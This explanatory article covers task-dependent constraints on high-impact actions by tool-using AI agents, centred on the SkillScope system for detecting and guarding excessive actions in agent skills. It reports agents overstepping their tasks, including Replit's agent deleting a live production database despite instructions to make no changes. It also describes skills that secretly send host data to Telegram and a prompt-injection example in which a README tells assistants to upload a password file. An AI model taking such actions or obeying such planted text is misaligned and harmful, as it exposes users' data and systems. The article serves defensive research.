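# Control-flow constraints on high-impact actions by tool-using AI agents

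## When a permitted action is more than the task needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are programs that read files, search the web, run commands or send messages. Tools let the agent finish jobs that a chatbot could only describe, but they also let it cause lasting effects, such as deleting a folder or sending an email that nobody can recall. A control-flow constraint is a rule that limits which actions an agent can take, in what order, or under what conditions. It addresses the problem that an agent with permission to send files for one job usually keeps that permission during the next, when sending anything would be a mistake.

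High-impact actions are those with a consequential effect. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples: reading sensitive data, sending data out, running a command, and changing stored state. None of these is wrong in itself, and many users want agents to do them. A high-impact action is excessive when the current task does not authorize it or does not need it. Many papers call such actions "over-privileged".

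### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. Other tool-using agents run the same basic loop. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, and the user's request. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder.

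The harness, not the model, runs each command. It appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then output another call. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user without another tool call. A single request can set off hundreds of calls, according to Bolin, and the main product is often a change on the user's machine, with the closing message little more than a notice that the work is over. Users who read only that message learn little about the steps in between.

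Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and adds the full text of the README to the next prompt. From then on, the model reads the user's request and the file's contents as text in one prompt, although the harness labels the file's contents as tool output.

A program's control flow is the order in which its steps can run, together with the conditions that decide which step comes next. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes it in advance. Anthropic's developer guide *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which predefined code paths connect the model to its tools. In an agent, the model usually chooses the next step at run time, based on the request and the results of earlier calls. It can therefore call any available tool at any step unless something outside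 the model prevents it. Someone reading the agent's code cannot tell whether the agent will summarize a file or upload it after reading it.

### Skills

Much of what guides the model now comes from skills written by third parties. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December, and public marketplaces now distribute tens of thousands of skills.

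An agent loads a skill in stages. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format, requires each skill folder to contain a file named SKILL.md that opens with a name and a description. When the agent starts up, it loads those two fields for every installed skill, using roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a request seems to match the description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, which has the step-by-step instructions. It opens the other files in the folder, including scripts, only when the task needs them.

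Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. The skill's SKILL.md refers to a separate file on filling out forms, which the model opens only if the user has a form to fill. The folder also holds a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and the model can run it without loading its text into the prompt. This saves space, but it also means that the model can run a script it has never read, in which case neither the model nor the user sees what else the script does.

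Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct the model to send data out or take other unintended actions. It recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others, especially for instructions or code that connect to outside network addresses. Such an audit is more useful for a plainly hostile skill than for one whose outside connection is a legitimate feature that some users want and others never asked for.

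### Least privilege when the job keeps changing

The principle that applies here is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that it minimizes interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

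The least set of privileges depends on the job. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservations clerks may book and cancel seats for people whose names they can supply, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights. Those jobs change little from day to day, so an administrator can set the authority for each one in advance. A general-purpose agent, however, gets a new job with every request. "Summarize this folder" needs fewer privileges than "summarize this folder and email it to my accountant", even if the same user gives the same agent both requests a minute apart.

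Wu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a real skill named "deep-work". Its stated purpose is to track sessions of concentrated work on the user's own computer and draw a heatmap of them. When a user asks to see the graph for the last seven days, the agent needs only to read the local records, compute the report and display it. The skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to a recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect and send identifiers of the computer, its network settings and traces of past commands. The user gets the graph and may never learn about the other actions.

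Suppose the user instead asks the agent to generate the report and send it to a colleague on Telegram. The agent calls the same tool to send the same file over the same service, but now sending it is part of the task. The two cases differ in the request, so you can't tell them apart by looking at the action alone.

Any global rule on sending through Telegram would fail one of the two users, because a ban would block the sending that the second user needs and a permission would expose the first. The open skill format has an experimental field where an author can list pre-approved tools for a skill, such as all commands of the version-control program git. The list stays the same whatever the user asks for, so it works like a global permission. Labelling whole skills as malicious or benign has a similar problem, since a "malicious" verdict on deep-work would take away a working time tracker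 and a "benign" one would let the skill send out the host data.

Wu and colleagues give a second example, which counts against a flat ban even on collecting host data. A skill that analyses code repositories gathers details of the local environment and sends its report to a configured address. One user asks for an analysis that includes the host environment and for the report to go to that address, so both actions fit the request. Another user wants only a local summary of risky recent changes. For that user, reading environment files, which may contain secret keys, and uploading the report are both excessive.

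The examples require a constraint that depends on the task. Wu and colleagues built a system to supply one, also called *SkillScope*. It tests whether the request authorizes and needs an action, and places a condition before any action that fails the test. Users who ask for deep-work's send can therefore still use it.

### Where the excess comes from

Excessive actions have at least three sources, and an agent's log may look much the same whichever of them is at work.

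The deep-work case is an example of the first, a skill's own instructions or scripts. The author may be an attacker who hides a transmission inside a useful tool, or a careless developer who told the agent to gather "sufficient context" without saying where to stop. To see how common the problem is, Wu and colleagues gathered skills from public marketplaces and, after removing duplicates and broken packages, examined 68,312 of them. Their system confirmed at least one excessive action in 6,590, or a little under one in ten. The written instructions were responsible in 5,541 skills and the scripts in 1,498, with 449 in both groups. A scanner that inspects only code would therefore miss most of the cases, because most are written in natural language.

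Reviewers checked a sample of 300 flagged skills by hand and upheld about 94 percent of the flags after weighting, which supports the count of affected skills. That count does not measure how often users run into the problem, because the system used a language model to write test requests aimed at the parts of each skill that already looked suspicious.

An agent with no skill installed, working on a harmless request, can also choose a step that goes beyond the task. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a bug report and propose a patch. The agent only needs to read the file, so editing the code exceeds the task even if the edit is correct. Their other examples include reading unrelated records and using a more powerful tool than the work requires. They describe a benchmark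 for this last behavior, ToolPrivBench, in which either a weaker or a stronger tool would do the job. It records whether the agent uses the stronger tool immediately or switches to it after the weaker one fails temporarily.

More capable models do not seem to avoid this problem. Tu and Tu report that FORTIS, a benchmark covering ten leading models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found substantial excess, and more of it when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience. In their own tests, a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, went beyond what the task needed in 4.56 percent of runs, despite being prompted to use the least privilege necessary. Well over half of the 2,896 runs used tasks they class as safety-heavy, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

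An agent can do damage in the course of ordinary work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live production database. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it still had the technical access to run the destructive command. His account involved no outside attacker. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

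Prompt injection adds an outside attacker. The term refers to text in outside data that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the agent loop puts whatever a tool returns into the prompt. For instance, the README from the earlier example could contain a line telling AI assistants to upload the user's password file to a certain address. If the model follows that line, the agent performs an upload that no skill requested and that the user, who asked for a diagram, did not request either. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or the computer, only the ability to put text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document.

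Hostile skills and prompt injection are not always clearly distinct, and several of the papers that Wu and colleagues cite also use "prompt injection" for hostile text inside skill files. The distinction still matters for defence. An agent that follows orders in a README has made an error, because a README is data. But someone installs a skill so that the agent will follow it, so an agent that sends deep-work's report to Telegram is following the skill's instructions.

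For this reason, a constraint that works against one source of unneeded actions may not work against another. Some defences against prompt injection make the agent fix its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data, so a line in a README cannot add a step. But if the agent trusts deep-work and reads its instructions before planning, the sequence already includes the Telegram send, and the defence does not remove it. A condition written into deep-work's instructions can stop the unwanted send during a local request, but it does not prevent an upload that a poisoned web page prompts through a different tool.

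When a model goes too far without a faulty skill or hostile text causing it, developers can check each proposed action against the task before it runs, or train the model to propose fewer excessive actions. Tu and Tu tried training. In the run they selected out of three, the share of test runs with an excessive action fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent, and the model completed more of its tasks than before. They still recommend keeping permission checks and isolating the agent's environment, because a trained model can still take excessive actions, and such an action on a live database does as much damage as it did before training.

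## Deciding that an action exceeds the task

Constraining excessive actions requires a way to tell them apart from legitimate ones. Wu and colleagues compare an action with what the user's request permits and check whether the task still succeeds without it. SkillScope runs each suspect skill on concrete requests, so it can check the actions an agent took in a real run as well as suspicious-looking text in a file.

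### Authorization and necessity

Both tests apply only to high-impact actions. Under the authorization test, what the action does, where its data comes from and goes, and its side effects must all fall within the authority that the request conveys. If you ask an agent to email a report to your accountant, it has authority to send that report to that person, but not to send it to anyone else or to attach the folder that the report came from.

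The necessity test compares two runs of the same request, one with the original skill and one with the action removed from it. The action is unnecessary if the run without it still achieves the user's goal and keeps the core flow, meaning the main steps and any side effects that the request calls for. The two outputs don't have to match. For example, the report from the second run may lack the line "I also sent this to Telegram".

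In the notation of logic, for an action *a* and a request *p*:

excessive(*a*, *p*) = high-impact(*a*) AND [NOT authorized(*a*, *p*) OR unnecessary(*a*, *p*)]

unnecessary(*a*, *p*) = core flow kept without *a* AND goal met without *a*

A high-impact action is legitimate only if the request authorizes it and the task fails without it. An unnecessary action is excessive even if the user would have allowed it, and an unauthorized action is excessive even if the skill cannot work without it.

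For the deep-work skill, the tests give these results:

| Action | Request | Authorized? | Necessary? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the local session records | Show my graph | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| Send the report on Telegram | Show my graph | No | No | Excessive |
| Send the report on Telegram | Send my report to a colleague on Telegram | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| Collect identifiers of the computer | Either | No | No | Excessive |

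The public skill *deepwork-tracker*, listed in the Playbooks directory, appears to be the original of deep-work. Its description openly mentions sharing the heatmap, for instance via Telegram, and its steps tell the agent to "always send" the report to one fixed recipient whenever the user asks to see the graph. This copy contains no step that collects host data. Whether the sharing exceeds the task depends on where authority comes from. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, authority comes only from the current request, so installing the skill does not authorize the sharing, though one could argue that anyone who installs it has agreed to that.

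Gen Agent Trust Hub's *deepwork-tracker* (2026), a security scan of a copy of the skill, labels the Telegram step unauthorized data exfiltration. That label would be wrong if the user had asked the agent to send the graph to that recipient.

The necessity test is less clear for the public copy than the table suggests. In that copy, the agent's steps are to generate the report, send it to Telegram, and optionally mention in the chat that it was sent. Without the sending step, there is no instruction to show the graph to the user. A sensible agent would display it anyway because the user asked for it, making the send unnecessary, but an agent that followed the remaining steps literally would show nothing, and the send would look necessary. The authorization test gives the same answer in both cases, because the user never asked for anything to leave the computer.

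### From a skill to a pair of runs

A skill contains both written instructions and code, and an excessive action may begin in one and finish in the other. SkillScope therefore starts by building an execution graph, in which each node is an action or a condition and arrows show how one node leads to another. An action node records whether the action comes from the instructions or the code, what operation it performs, and on what object. For example, "Sync the report to the incident endpoint" becomes an instruction-level node with the operation "send" and the object "report". Each node also points to its source passage so that SkillScope can later change the right line.

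SkillScope uses simple rules to find commands, section breaks and words such as "if" in the written instructions, then uses a language model to turn the prose into single actions and conditions. It parses scripts into syntax trees and traces how values and conditions pass from one operation to the next. It then draws an arrow from each instruction that runs a script to the script's entry point, and another from the script's output back to whichever instruction uses it. Without these links, a step that reads "run the monitor script" would look harmless even if the script uploads files.

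SkillScope next screens the actions to avoid testing them all. A language model compares each action, along with the steps that lead to it and follow from it, with the skill's declared purpose. It drops actions that plainly serve that purpose and keeps the rest as candidates. It is also supposed to keep actions that fit the purpose but might not suit a particular request. The description of deepwork-tracker, for example, announces the sharing, so a screen that dropped every action matching the description would leave the Telegram send untested.

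For each candidate, SkillScope follows the graph from the skill's entry point and collects the chains of actions that pass through the candidate. A language model turns each chain into a plausible user request. For example, a chain from the start through "summarize" to the end might become "Summarize recent commits in this repository." If the task needs material, SkillScope creates a small stand-in, such as a toy repository, a data file or a mock web service. It uses a request for validation only if the agent follows the intended chain when given that request.

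SkillScope then runs the skill twice on the same request, in an environment that isolates files, network connections and commands from the outside world. The original run uses the unmodified skill. For the replay, SkillScope deletes the instruction that calls for the candidate action. If the action is in a script, SkillScope disables only that behavior, for instance by making a function return immediately. Deleting the code could crash the rest of the script and make the action look necessary.

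A language model judges authorization by comparing the request with the action as the agent performed it in the original run. It judges necessity by reading summaries of both runs, with their outputs, and deciding whether the core flow remained intact and whether the user got what they asked for. Each verdict must include a reason and references to the supplied evidence. A separate program rejects malformed or inconsistent answers and prompts the model again. If five attempts fail, it marks the case unresolved.

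### Results on 200 labelled skills

To test the system, Wu and colleagues selected 200 skills from their marketplace collection, 100 with at least one excessive action and 100 without. They spread the sample across marketplaces, skill categories, file types and operation types. Two people examined each skill independently, and a third reviewed the cases they could not agree on. The annotators labelled 737 instances, each one action in one task, and found 507 excessive and 230 legitimate.

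SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100, for an F1 score of 94.53 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of deserving items that the system flags. For individual actions in a task, SkillScope's F1 score was 93.28 percent.

Of the 2,113 actions in the benchmark, 289 were excessive in at least one task. Screening kept 281 of them but also kept 129 legitimate actions, so nearly a third of the candidates were false alarms. By the end of validation, which includes the replay stage, 21 false alarms remained, and the system had lost only two more excessive actions.

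Wu and colleagues also replaced parts of the system with simpler substitutes, and each substitution lowered the per-skill F1:

| Version | F1 | Skills wrongly flagged | Skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.53% | 6 | 5 |
| Model reads the raw files, no graph | 73.74% | 25 | 27 |
| Requests written from the skill's description, not from the graph | 82.16% | 9 | 24 |
| Model judges necessity without running the skill | 79.22% | 25 | 18 |

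The errors fit the purpose of each part. Requests written from a skill's description alone seldom lead to false alarms, but they miss behavior the description does not suggest. A judge that never sees the skill run makes both kinds of mistake, presumably because it has to predict what would happen if a step were missing.

However, scores per skill are a weak test of whether the system's judgments depend on the user's request. A skill counts as excessive if any of its actions is excessive in any task, so a tool can score well by recognizing risky skills and ignoring requests. MalSkills, which detects malicious skills, reached an F1 of 86.87 percent on the same 200 skills, higher than any of the three reduced versions of SkillScope. Testing whether a system can allow a send action for one user and flag it for another requires a score for each action in each task, which Wu and colleagues do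 not report for the rival tools.

At that level, precision was 93.47 percent, meaning that about one in fifteen of the instances flagged as excessive was actually legitimate. SkillScope flagged a larger share of the legitimate instances, 33 of 230, or about 14 percent. Precision stays high because the benchmark contains more than twice as many excessive instances as legitimate ones. A rule that called every instance excessive would have a precision of 69 percent and an F1 of about 82 percent.

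SkillScope's precision depends on what proportion of high-impact actions are excessive. If only one in ten were excessive, and SkillScope made errors at the same rates as on the benchmark, it would flag about 93 excessive and 129 legitimate actions in every thousand, and its precision would fall to roughly 42 percent. Nobody knows the true proportion in everyday use, so the precision measured on the benchmark may not hold there.

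The annotators used the same definition that SkillScope applies to label each action. They decided whether the request authorized the action, then compared an original and a modified run to decide whether the task needed it. The scores therefore measure how closely SkillScope matches people who follow that definition. A flaw in the definition would affect both the labels and the system, so the scores would stay high.

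### How common excessive skills are

Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 marketplace skills. Screening found candidate excessive actions in 8,328 of them, and validation confirmed at least one in 6,590, or 9.6 percent of the total. SkillScope generated 16,743 requests for the candidates, and 7,033 of these led to an excessive action. Slightly more than half of the affected skills ran commands, code or database queries that the task did not call for, while the rest collected or sent too much data.

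In the manual audit, reviewers upheld 189 of 200 flags on skills where only the written instructions were at fault and 93 of 100 on skills where code was involved. Weighting the two groups by how common they are gives an overall rate of 94.16 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 91.47 to 96.85 percent). At that rate, about 6,200 of the 6,590 flagged skills would meet the definition of excessive, or 9.1 percent of the marketplace sample.

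The interval covers only the sampling error from choosing which flags to review. The reviewers worked from evidence that SkillScope had produced, including its explanation of why each action was excessive, and this may have inclined them to agree. Without that explanation, they might have upheld fewer flags.

The audit also covered only flagged skills, so it doesn't measure how many excessive skills SkillScope missed. Nearly 60,000 skills had no candidate after screening, and SkillScope never tested them in a pair of runs. If one in a hundred contained an excessive action, the total would rise by about 600. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 excessive skills in the benchmark, which is somewhat reassuring, but the benchmark was chosen to contain equal numbers of good and bad skills, so the detection rate may differ in a marketplace.

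The benchmark and the audit are hard to reconcile if you apply the benchmark's error rates to the whole marketplace. On the benchmark, SkillScope wrongly flagged 6 percent of the skills without excessive actions. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged nearly 4,000 marketplace skills, and only about 40 percent of its flags would be correct, whereas the audit found that 94 percent were. The benchmark's harmless skills may be unusually hard to classify, because Wu and colleagues chose the sample to cover many kinds of operation. Six errors in a hundred are also few from which to estimate a rate. Alternatively, the audit may have overstated how many flags were correct. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged skills, and hiding SkillScope's explanations from the reviewers, would help to explain the discrepancy.

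*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem through its sampling. The researchers studied 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces and chose which ones to run without regard to any earlier sign of risk. But they examined what a skill can do once a user installs it, so their results cannot replace an estimate of how often skills exceed a given task.

### Where the definition gives the wrong answer

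The thought experiments below are based on the definition, not on SkillScope's tests. They show that an action can matter even when the task succeeds without it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last year's log files, and the skill copies them to a backup folder first. In the replay, SkillScope removes the backup step. The agent still deletes the logs and the core flow still completes, so the backup is unnecessary. It also changes stored state, which makes it a high-impact action. The backup is therefore excessive under the definition, although many users would be glad of it if they found they had deleted the wrong year.

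Even if the judge decides that a request to delete files implies permission to back them up first, the backup still fails the necessity test, and failing either test is enough. Limiting the definition to high-impact actions exempts precautions such as asking the user to confirm or counting the files first, but not precautions that write a file or run a command. The backup passes only if the user asks for it, because the request then requires the copy as a side effect and the replay fails without it.

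In general, completing a task does not show which accidents a precaution would have prevented. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment, which cut instructions from skills when agents could complete the tasks without them. Task success remained acceptable, but all the models tested failed a separate check of whether the agent would still stay within its authority when permissions or conditions changed. Instructions that seemed redundant in ordinary runs had mattered under other conditions.

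Redundant actions cause a different error. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a report so that colleagues can read it, and the skill uploads the report to two servers, either of which would be enough. When SkillScope removes either upload alone, colleagues can still read the report on the other server, so each upload is classified as unnecessary. Each verdict is correct by the definition, but removing both uploads would leave colleagues unable to read the report.

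This happens because the replay removes one action at a time, and two actions that are each unnecessary separately may not be unnecessary together. Authorization again doesn't help, because the user asked for the report to go online and both uploads are authorized. One remedy is to test every combination, but *n* candidates in a task take 2ⁿ − 1 replays, which is seven for three candidates and more than a thousand for ten. Another remedy, which needs fewer replays, is to leave each action confirmed as unnecessary out of all later replays. Once the upload to A is removed, the upload to B becomes necessary and stays. The choice of server then depends on which upload SkillScope tests first, so a careless order could keep the riskier destination.

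It is unclear how often such pairs occur in practice. All 249 legitimate tasks still finished after SkillScope constrained the skills, which suggests that redundant actions seldom caused problems in that benchmark. A condition that allows an action when the user explicitly asks for it would also resolve some of these cases.

The authorization test is most useful when a skill's author has made an unwanted action necessary. Suppose a version of deep-work has a script that draws the heatmap only after uploading the session records to the author's server. In the replay without the upload, the user gets no heatmap, so the upload passes the necessity test, even though the user's computer could have drawn the heatmap by itself. A hostile author who knew about the necessity test could write the script this way on purpose. The upload still fails the authorization test, because a user who asks to see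 a graph has not authorized sending records to a stranger.

That protection depends on how broadly the judge reads a request. People rarely list the steps they have in mind. A user who asks an agent to fix a failing test hasn't mentioned running commands, reading configuration files or downloading a missing package, but the agent may need to do all of these. A judge that accepts only what the user mentions will call many necessary steps excessive, while one that accepts anything helpful to the goal will allow the heatmap upload. The definition doesn't set a limit between these extremes, so the judge has to choose one when interpreting the request.

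Other researchers compare an agent's actions with a standard fixed in advance for each task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counts a call as unnecessary if it is not on the task's list of expected actions. *FORTIS* (2026) compares the tools a model selects with a minimum set sufficient for the task. Tu and Tu rate each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, running code and reaching outside the environment. For each kind, they take the highest rating in the run and count only the amount above a level that reviewers approved for the task.

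A fixed standard needs no replay and can treat redundant actions correctly. If it lists one of two uploads, only the other is excessive. Under Tu and Tu's method, a backup may add little, because deleting files already requires authority to change data, although a leftover copy could raise the score for lasting effects. However, someone has to prepare the standard for every task. This is feasible for a benchmark, but much harder for the thousands of different requests that SkillScope generated from marketplace skills.

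### Differences between runs

Wu and colleagues compare one original run with one replay for each request and candidate. Language models do not always make the same choices twice, so the replay can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing action. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may affect their verdicts.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how unstable such runs can be. They restored an agent's recorded run to an earlier point, replayed the agent's own action and let the agent continue five times. Although the replay changed nothing, only 41 of the 65 runs that had originally succeeded did so again in at least four of the five continuations. The agents used deliberately small models on difficult office tasks, so stronger models on simple requests would probably be more consistent.

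Canale and Soulis deal with this by replaying the original action as a placebo alongside the changed one, with five fresh continuations of each. They credit the change only with the difference in outcomes. SkillScope could similarly run several replays with the candidate action removed and several with nothing removed. If the task failed as often in both groups, the removal would not be the cause. With a single pair of runs, an unlucky replay can make an unnecessary action look necessary, and SkillScope will then miss that action unless the authorization test flags it.

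The environment can vary as well as the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used a fixed program in place of a language model and restored saved copies of a simulated tool environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the random-number generator's position, and restoring that position removed the differences. Whether the task succeeded did not change in any of the 24 states, which suggests that judging a replay by whether it met the goal is safer than comparing its steps.

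When a model chooses its own steps, two runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the option a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. Over the next three steps, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. This change is harsher than skipping a side step such as deep-work's send, because it forces the agent onto another path. Even so, a judge who compares two runs often has to decide whether a different route still counts as the same core flow.

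An agent may also perform the removed action anyway. If a user asks to receive a report on Telegram and SkillScope deletes the skill's instruction to send it, the agent still has the user's request and may still have a messaging tool. It can send the report without the instruction, and the task succeeds. A judge that overlooks the send would wrongly conclude that sending was unnecessary. The definition requires a run without the action, which excludes this replay, but the judge has to notice that the agent still sent the report.

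### Errors by the judge

The choice of judge changes the results considerably. Wu and colleagues gave the same 737 instances to four models:

| Judge | Legitimate instances labelled excessive (of 230) | Excessive instances missed (of 507) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (10%) | 65 (13%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 33 (14%) | 35 (7%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52 (23%) | 56 (11%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70 (30%) | 79 (16%) |

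Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest legitimate actions but missed nearly twice as many excessive ones as GPT-5.1, the default. Wu and colleagues suggest that it was stricter about small differences between the two runs, and so less likely to conclude that the task had still been completed after the removal.

Because the definition joins its two tests with "or", a judge that errs on either authorization or necessity will mislabel a legitimate action. If each test wrongly failed 7.5 percent of legitimate actions, independently of the other, the combined error rate would be 1 − 0.925², or about 14 percent, which is the rate GPT-5.1 produced. Wu and colleagues do not break the errors down by test, so the actual split is unknown.

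Judging whether an agent met the user's goal is itself difficult. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five models to distinguish real successes in simulated customer service from runs in which the agent claimed to have finished the task but had not. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to believe an agent that closed with a confident statement. In SkillScope, a judge with this weakness would accept a failed replay as a success and call a necessary action unnecessary.

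SkillScope's judge has the advantage of a second run to compare with, and it reads a list of actions along with the final message. A list of actions does not by itself make a judge reliable. Three of Advani's judges did little better than guessing when they saw only the agents' calls. However, his sample deliberately included many misleading runs, and his judges are now old models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges misclassified between 9 and 24 percent of runs by agents that operate phones.

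A newer model can do better when given more specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used written criteria to judge the process and result of agents' work on 50 skill-based tasks. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 percent of 941 decisions, about as often as it agreed with itself across two runs. Those criteria covered whether the agent had done the work properly. It is harder to write a criterion for whether a user's request authorizes a step it doesn't mention, and people may disagree about that too.

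## Guards that skip an action unless the task asks for it

Once SkillScope has confirmed that an action was excessive in some task, the simplest repair is to delete the action from the skill. For deep-work, this would stop the unwanted Telegram messages, but it would also remove the feature for users who want to send the report to a colleague. SkillScope tests each action only on a limited set of requests it generates, and Wu and colleagues note that a later user may need the action for a task outside that set.

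SkillScope therefore keeps the action in the skill but puts a guard in front of it. The guard is a condition on the current task, and the agent skips the action unless the condition holds. In the execution graph, SkillScope removes the arrow that led straight to the action and inserts a node containing the condition, so an agent that follows the steps in order no longer reaches the action automatically.

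### Deriving the condition

SkillScope derives each condition from the requests it used in validation and the verdict it reached on each one. It could copy the wording of a request that needed the action, but the guard would then fail for anyone who phrased the same request differently. To avoid this, SkillScope describes every request in a fixed set of fields:

- the user's goal
- the operation the user asks for, such as generating, reading or sending
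- the object of that operation, such as a report or a set of files
- the scope, meaning whether the effect stays on the computer, spans several resources or is visible outside
- the destination, if the user names one
- whether the user explicitly asks for the side effect that the action produces
- the verdict on the action for this request

SkillScope leaves out requests with unresolved verdicts. It then replaces synonyms with a common term, so "send", "sync" and "upload" all become external transmission when they concern the same object and destination. It groups requests whose descriptions are now equivalent, and each group represents a type of task. Finally, SkillScope looks for a condition that admits the groups that explicitly require the action and excludes those in which the action was excessive.

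Wu and colleagues work through the example of sending deep-work's report to Telegram, which they write as send(report, Telegram). They use four requests:

| Request | Operation | Scope | Destination | Verdict on sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a local report of my history | Generate | Local | None | Excessive |
| Show my heatmap locally | Show | Local | None | Excessive |
| Generate the report and send it to Alex on Telegram | Send | External | Telegram | Legitimate |
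| Sync the report to the configured Telegram recipient | Sync | External | Telegram | Legitimate |

The first two requests form a group of local-report tasks. "Send" and "sync" now count as the same operation, so the last two form a group of external-sharing tasks. The groups differ in operation, scope and destination. The object doesn't separate them, because all four requests concern the report or its heatmap, but the guarded step sends the report and nothing else, so SkillScope includes the object too. The resulting condition, *C*, is:

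*C* = the user explicitly asks to send or sync AND the object is the report AND the destination is Telegram

The new node is the pair ⟨*C*, send(report, Telegram)⟩. The two local requests fail the first and third parts of *C*, so the agent skips the send. The other two requests satisfy all three parts, so the agent sends the report. The formula omits scope because sending anything to Telegram is always external.

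The same condition also covers some requests beyond the four. If a user asks the agent to email the report to an accountant, the agent skips the Telegram step because the report isn't going to Telegram, although it can still send the email with another tool. The agent also skips the step if a user asks it to send the raw session records to Telegram, because those records are not the report.

However, *C* checks the service but not the recipient. In the public copy of the skill, listed in the skills.sh directory as *deepwork-tracker*, the sending step contains the Telegram ID of one fixed contact, Alex. If a user asks the agent to send the report to Beth on Telegram, all three parts of *C* hold, but the step behind the guard still contains Alex's ID. A sensible agent would follow the user's request, but the guard would not prevent it from sending the report to Alex. The destination field can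 hold a recipient as well as a service, so SkillScope could have written a narrower condition.

The word "explicitly" also makes the guard stricter than the authorization test, which requires only that an action fall within the authority the request conveys. Suppose a user who always shares the weekly report on Telegram says, "Share this week's progress with the team as usual." The request plainly includes the send, but it names neither the report nor Telegram. An agent that applies *C* literally will therefore skip the send. This is a false block, meaning a refusal of an action that the task legitimately required. A looser condition would avoid it but allow more sends that nobody asked for.

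### Writing the guard into a skill

When an action comes from the written instructions, SkillScope adds the condition to SKILL.md as a plain-language sentence. In the public copy of deep-work, the instruction to "always send" the output could become "Send the output to Telegram only if the user asks for the report to be sent there." SkillScope does not use a keyword check for this condition, because a check for the word "send" would miss "let Alex see this on Telegram" and wrongly match "don't send this anywhere".

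A guard may also require changes to the steps around it. If a guard skips the send but the public copy's optional closing message is unchanged, the agent could tell the user about a Telegram message that was never sent. The public copy also has no step that displays the graph, so the repaired skill would need one.

Scripts are harder to repair. A single function may read the session records, draw the heatmap and upload the result, with each step using values from the one before, so deleting the upload could crash the rest. An "if" statement around the upload would need a precise test of whether the user meant to ask for it, and the script can't interpret a request written in natural language.

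SkillScope splits the script by having a language model move the code for the excessive behavior into a separate unit. The model uses standard refactoring methods, such as extracting part of a long function into its own function. For deep-work, this could produce one script that draws the heatmap and another that uploads it. SkillScope then adds a sentence to SKILL.md describing the kind of task each script suits, and the agent's model chooses between the scripts.

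Splitting drawing and uploading into separate scripts gives stronger protection than a guard in the instructions alone. If the model chooses the script that only draws the heatmap, that script cannot upload anything because it contains no upload code. The model can still choose the wrong script or upload the file with another tool.

All of this rewriting happens before anyone uses the skill. A marketplace could do it before publishing the skill, or a company before letting employees install it. The result is an ordinary skill folder with a changed SKILL.md and, where necessary, changed scripts. SkillScope is not running when a user makes a request, so the agent's own model reads the condition along with the other instructions, compares it with the request and decides whether to take the step. If the model overlooks the condition or misjudges the request, nothing in the repaired skill stops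 the send.

Other tools that repair skills treat this dependence on the model as a weakness. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that proposes changes to unsafe instructions. It classes a patch as partial mitigation if the patch only tells the agent to ask for confirmation, because hostile text may lead the agent to ignore that instruction. A guard in SKILL.md has the same weakness, since a web page that the agent reads could claim that the user wants the report on Telegram.

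Any change to a skill can also break something that worked. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) present a tool that finds security problems in skills and proposes minimal patches. They check from the text alone whether a patch removes a known attack, and acknowledge that only task-specific tests at run time could show that the skill's legitimate functions still work. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, ran their repaired skills.

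### How many excessive actions remain

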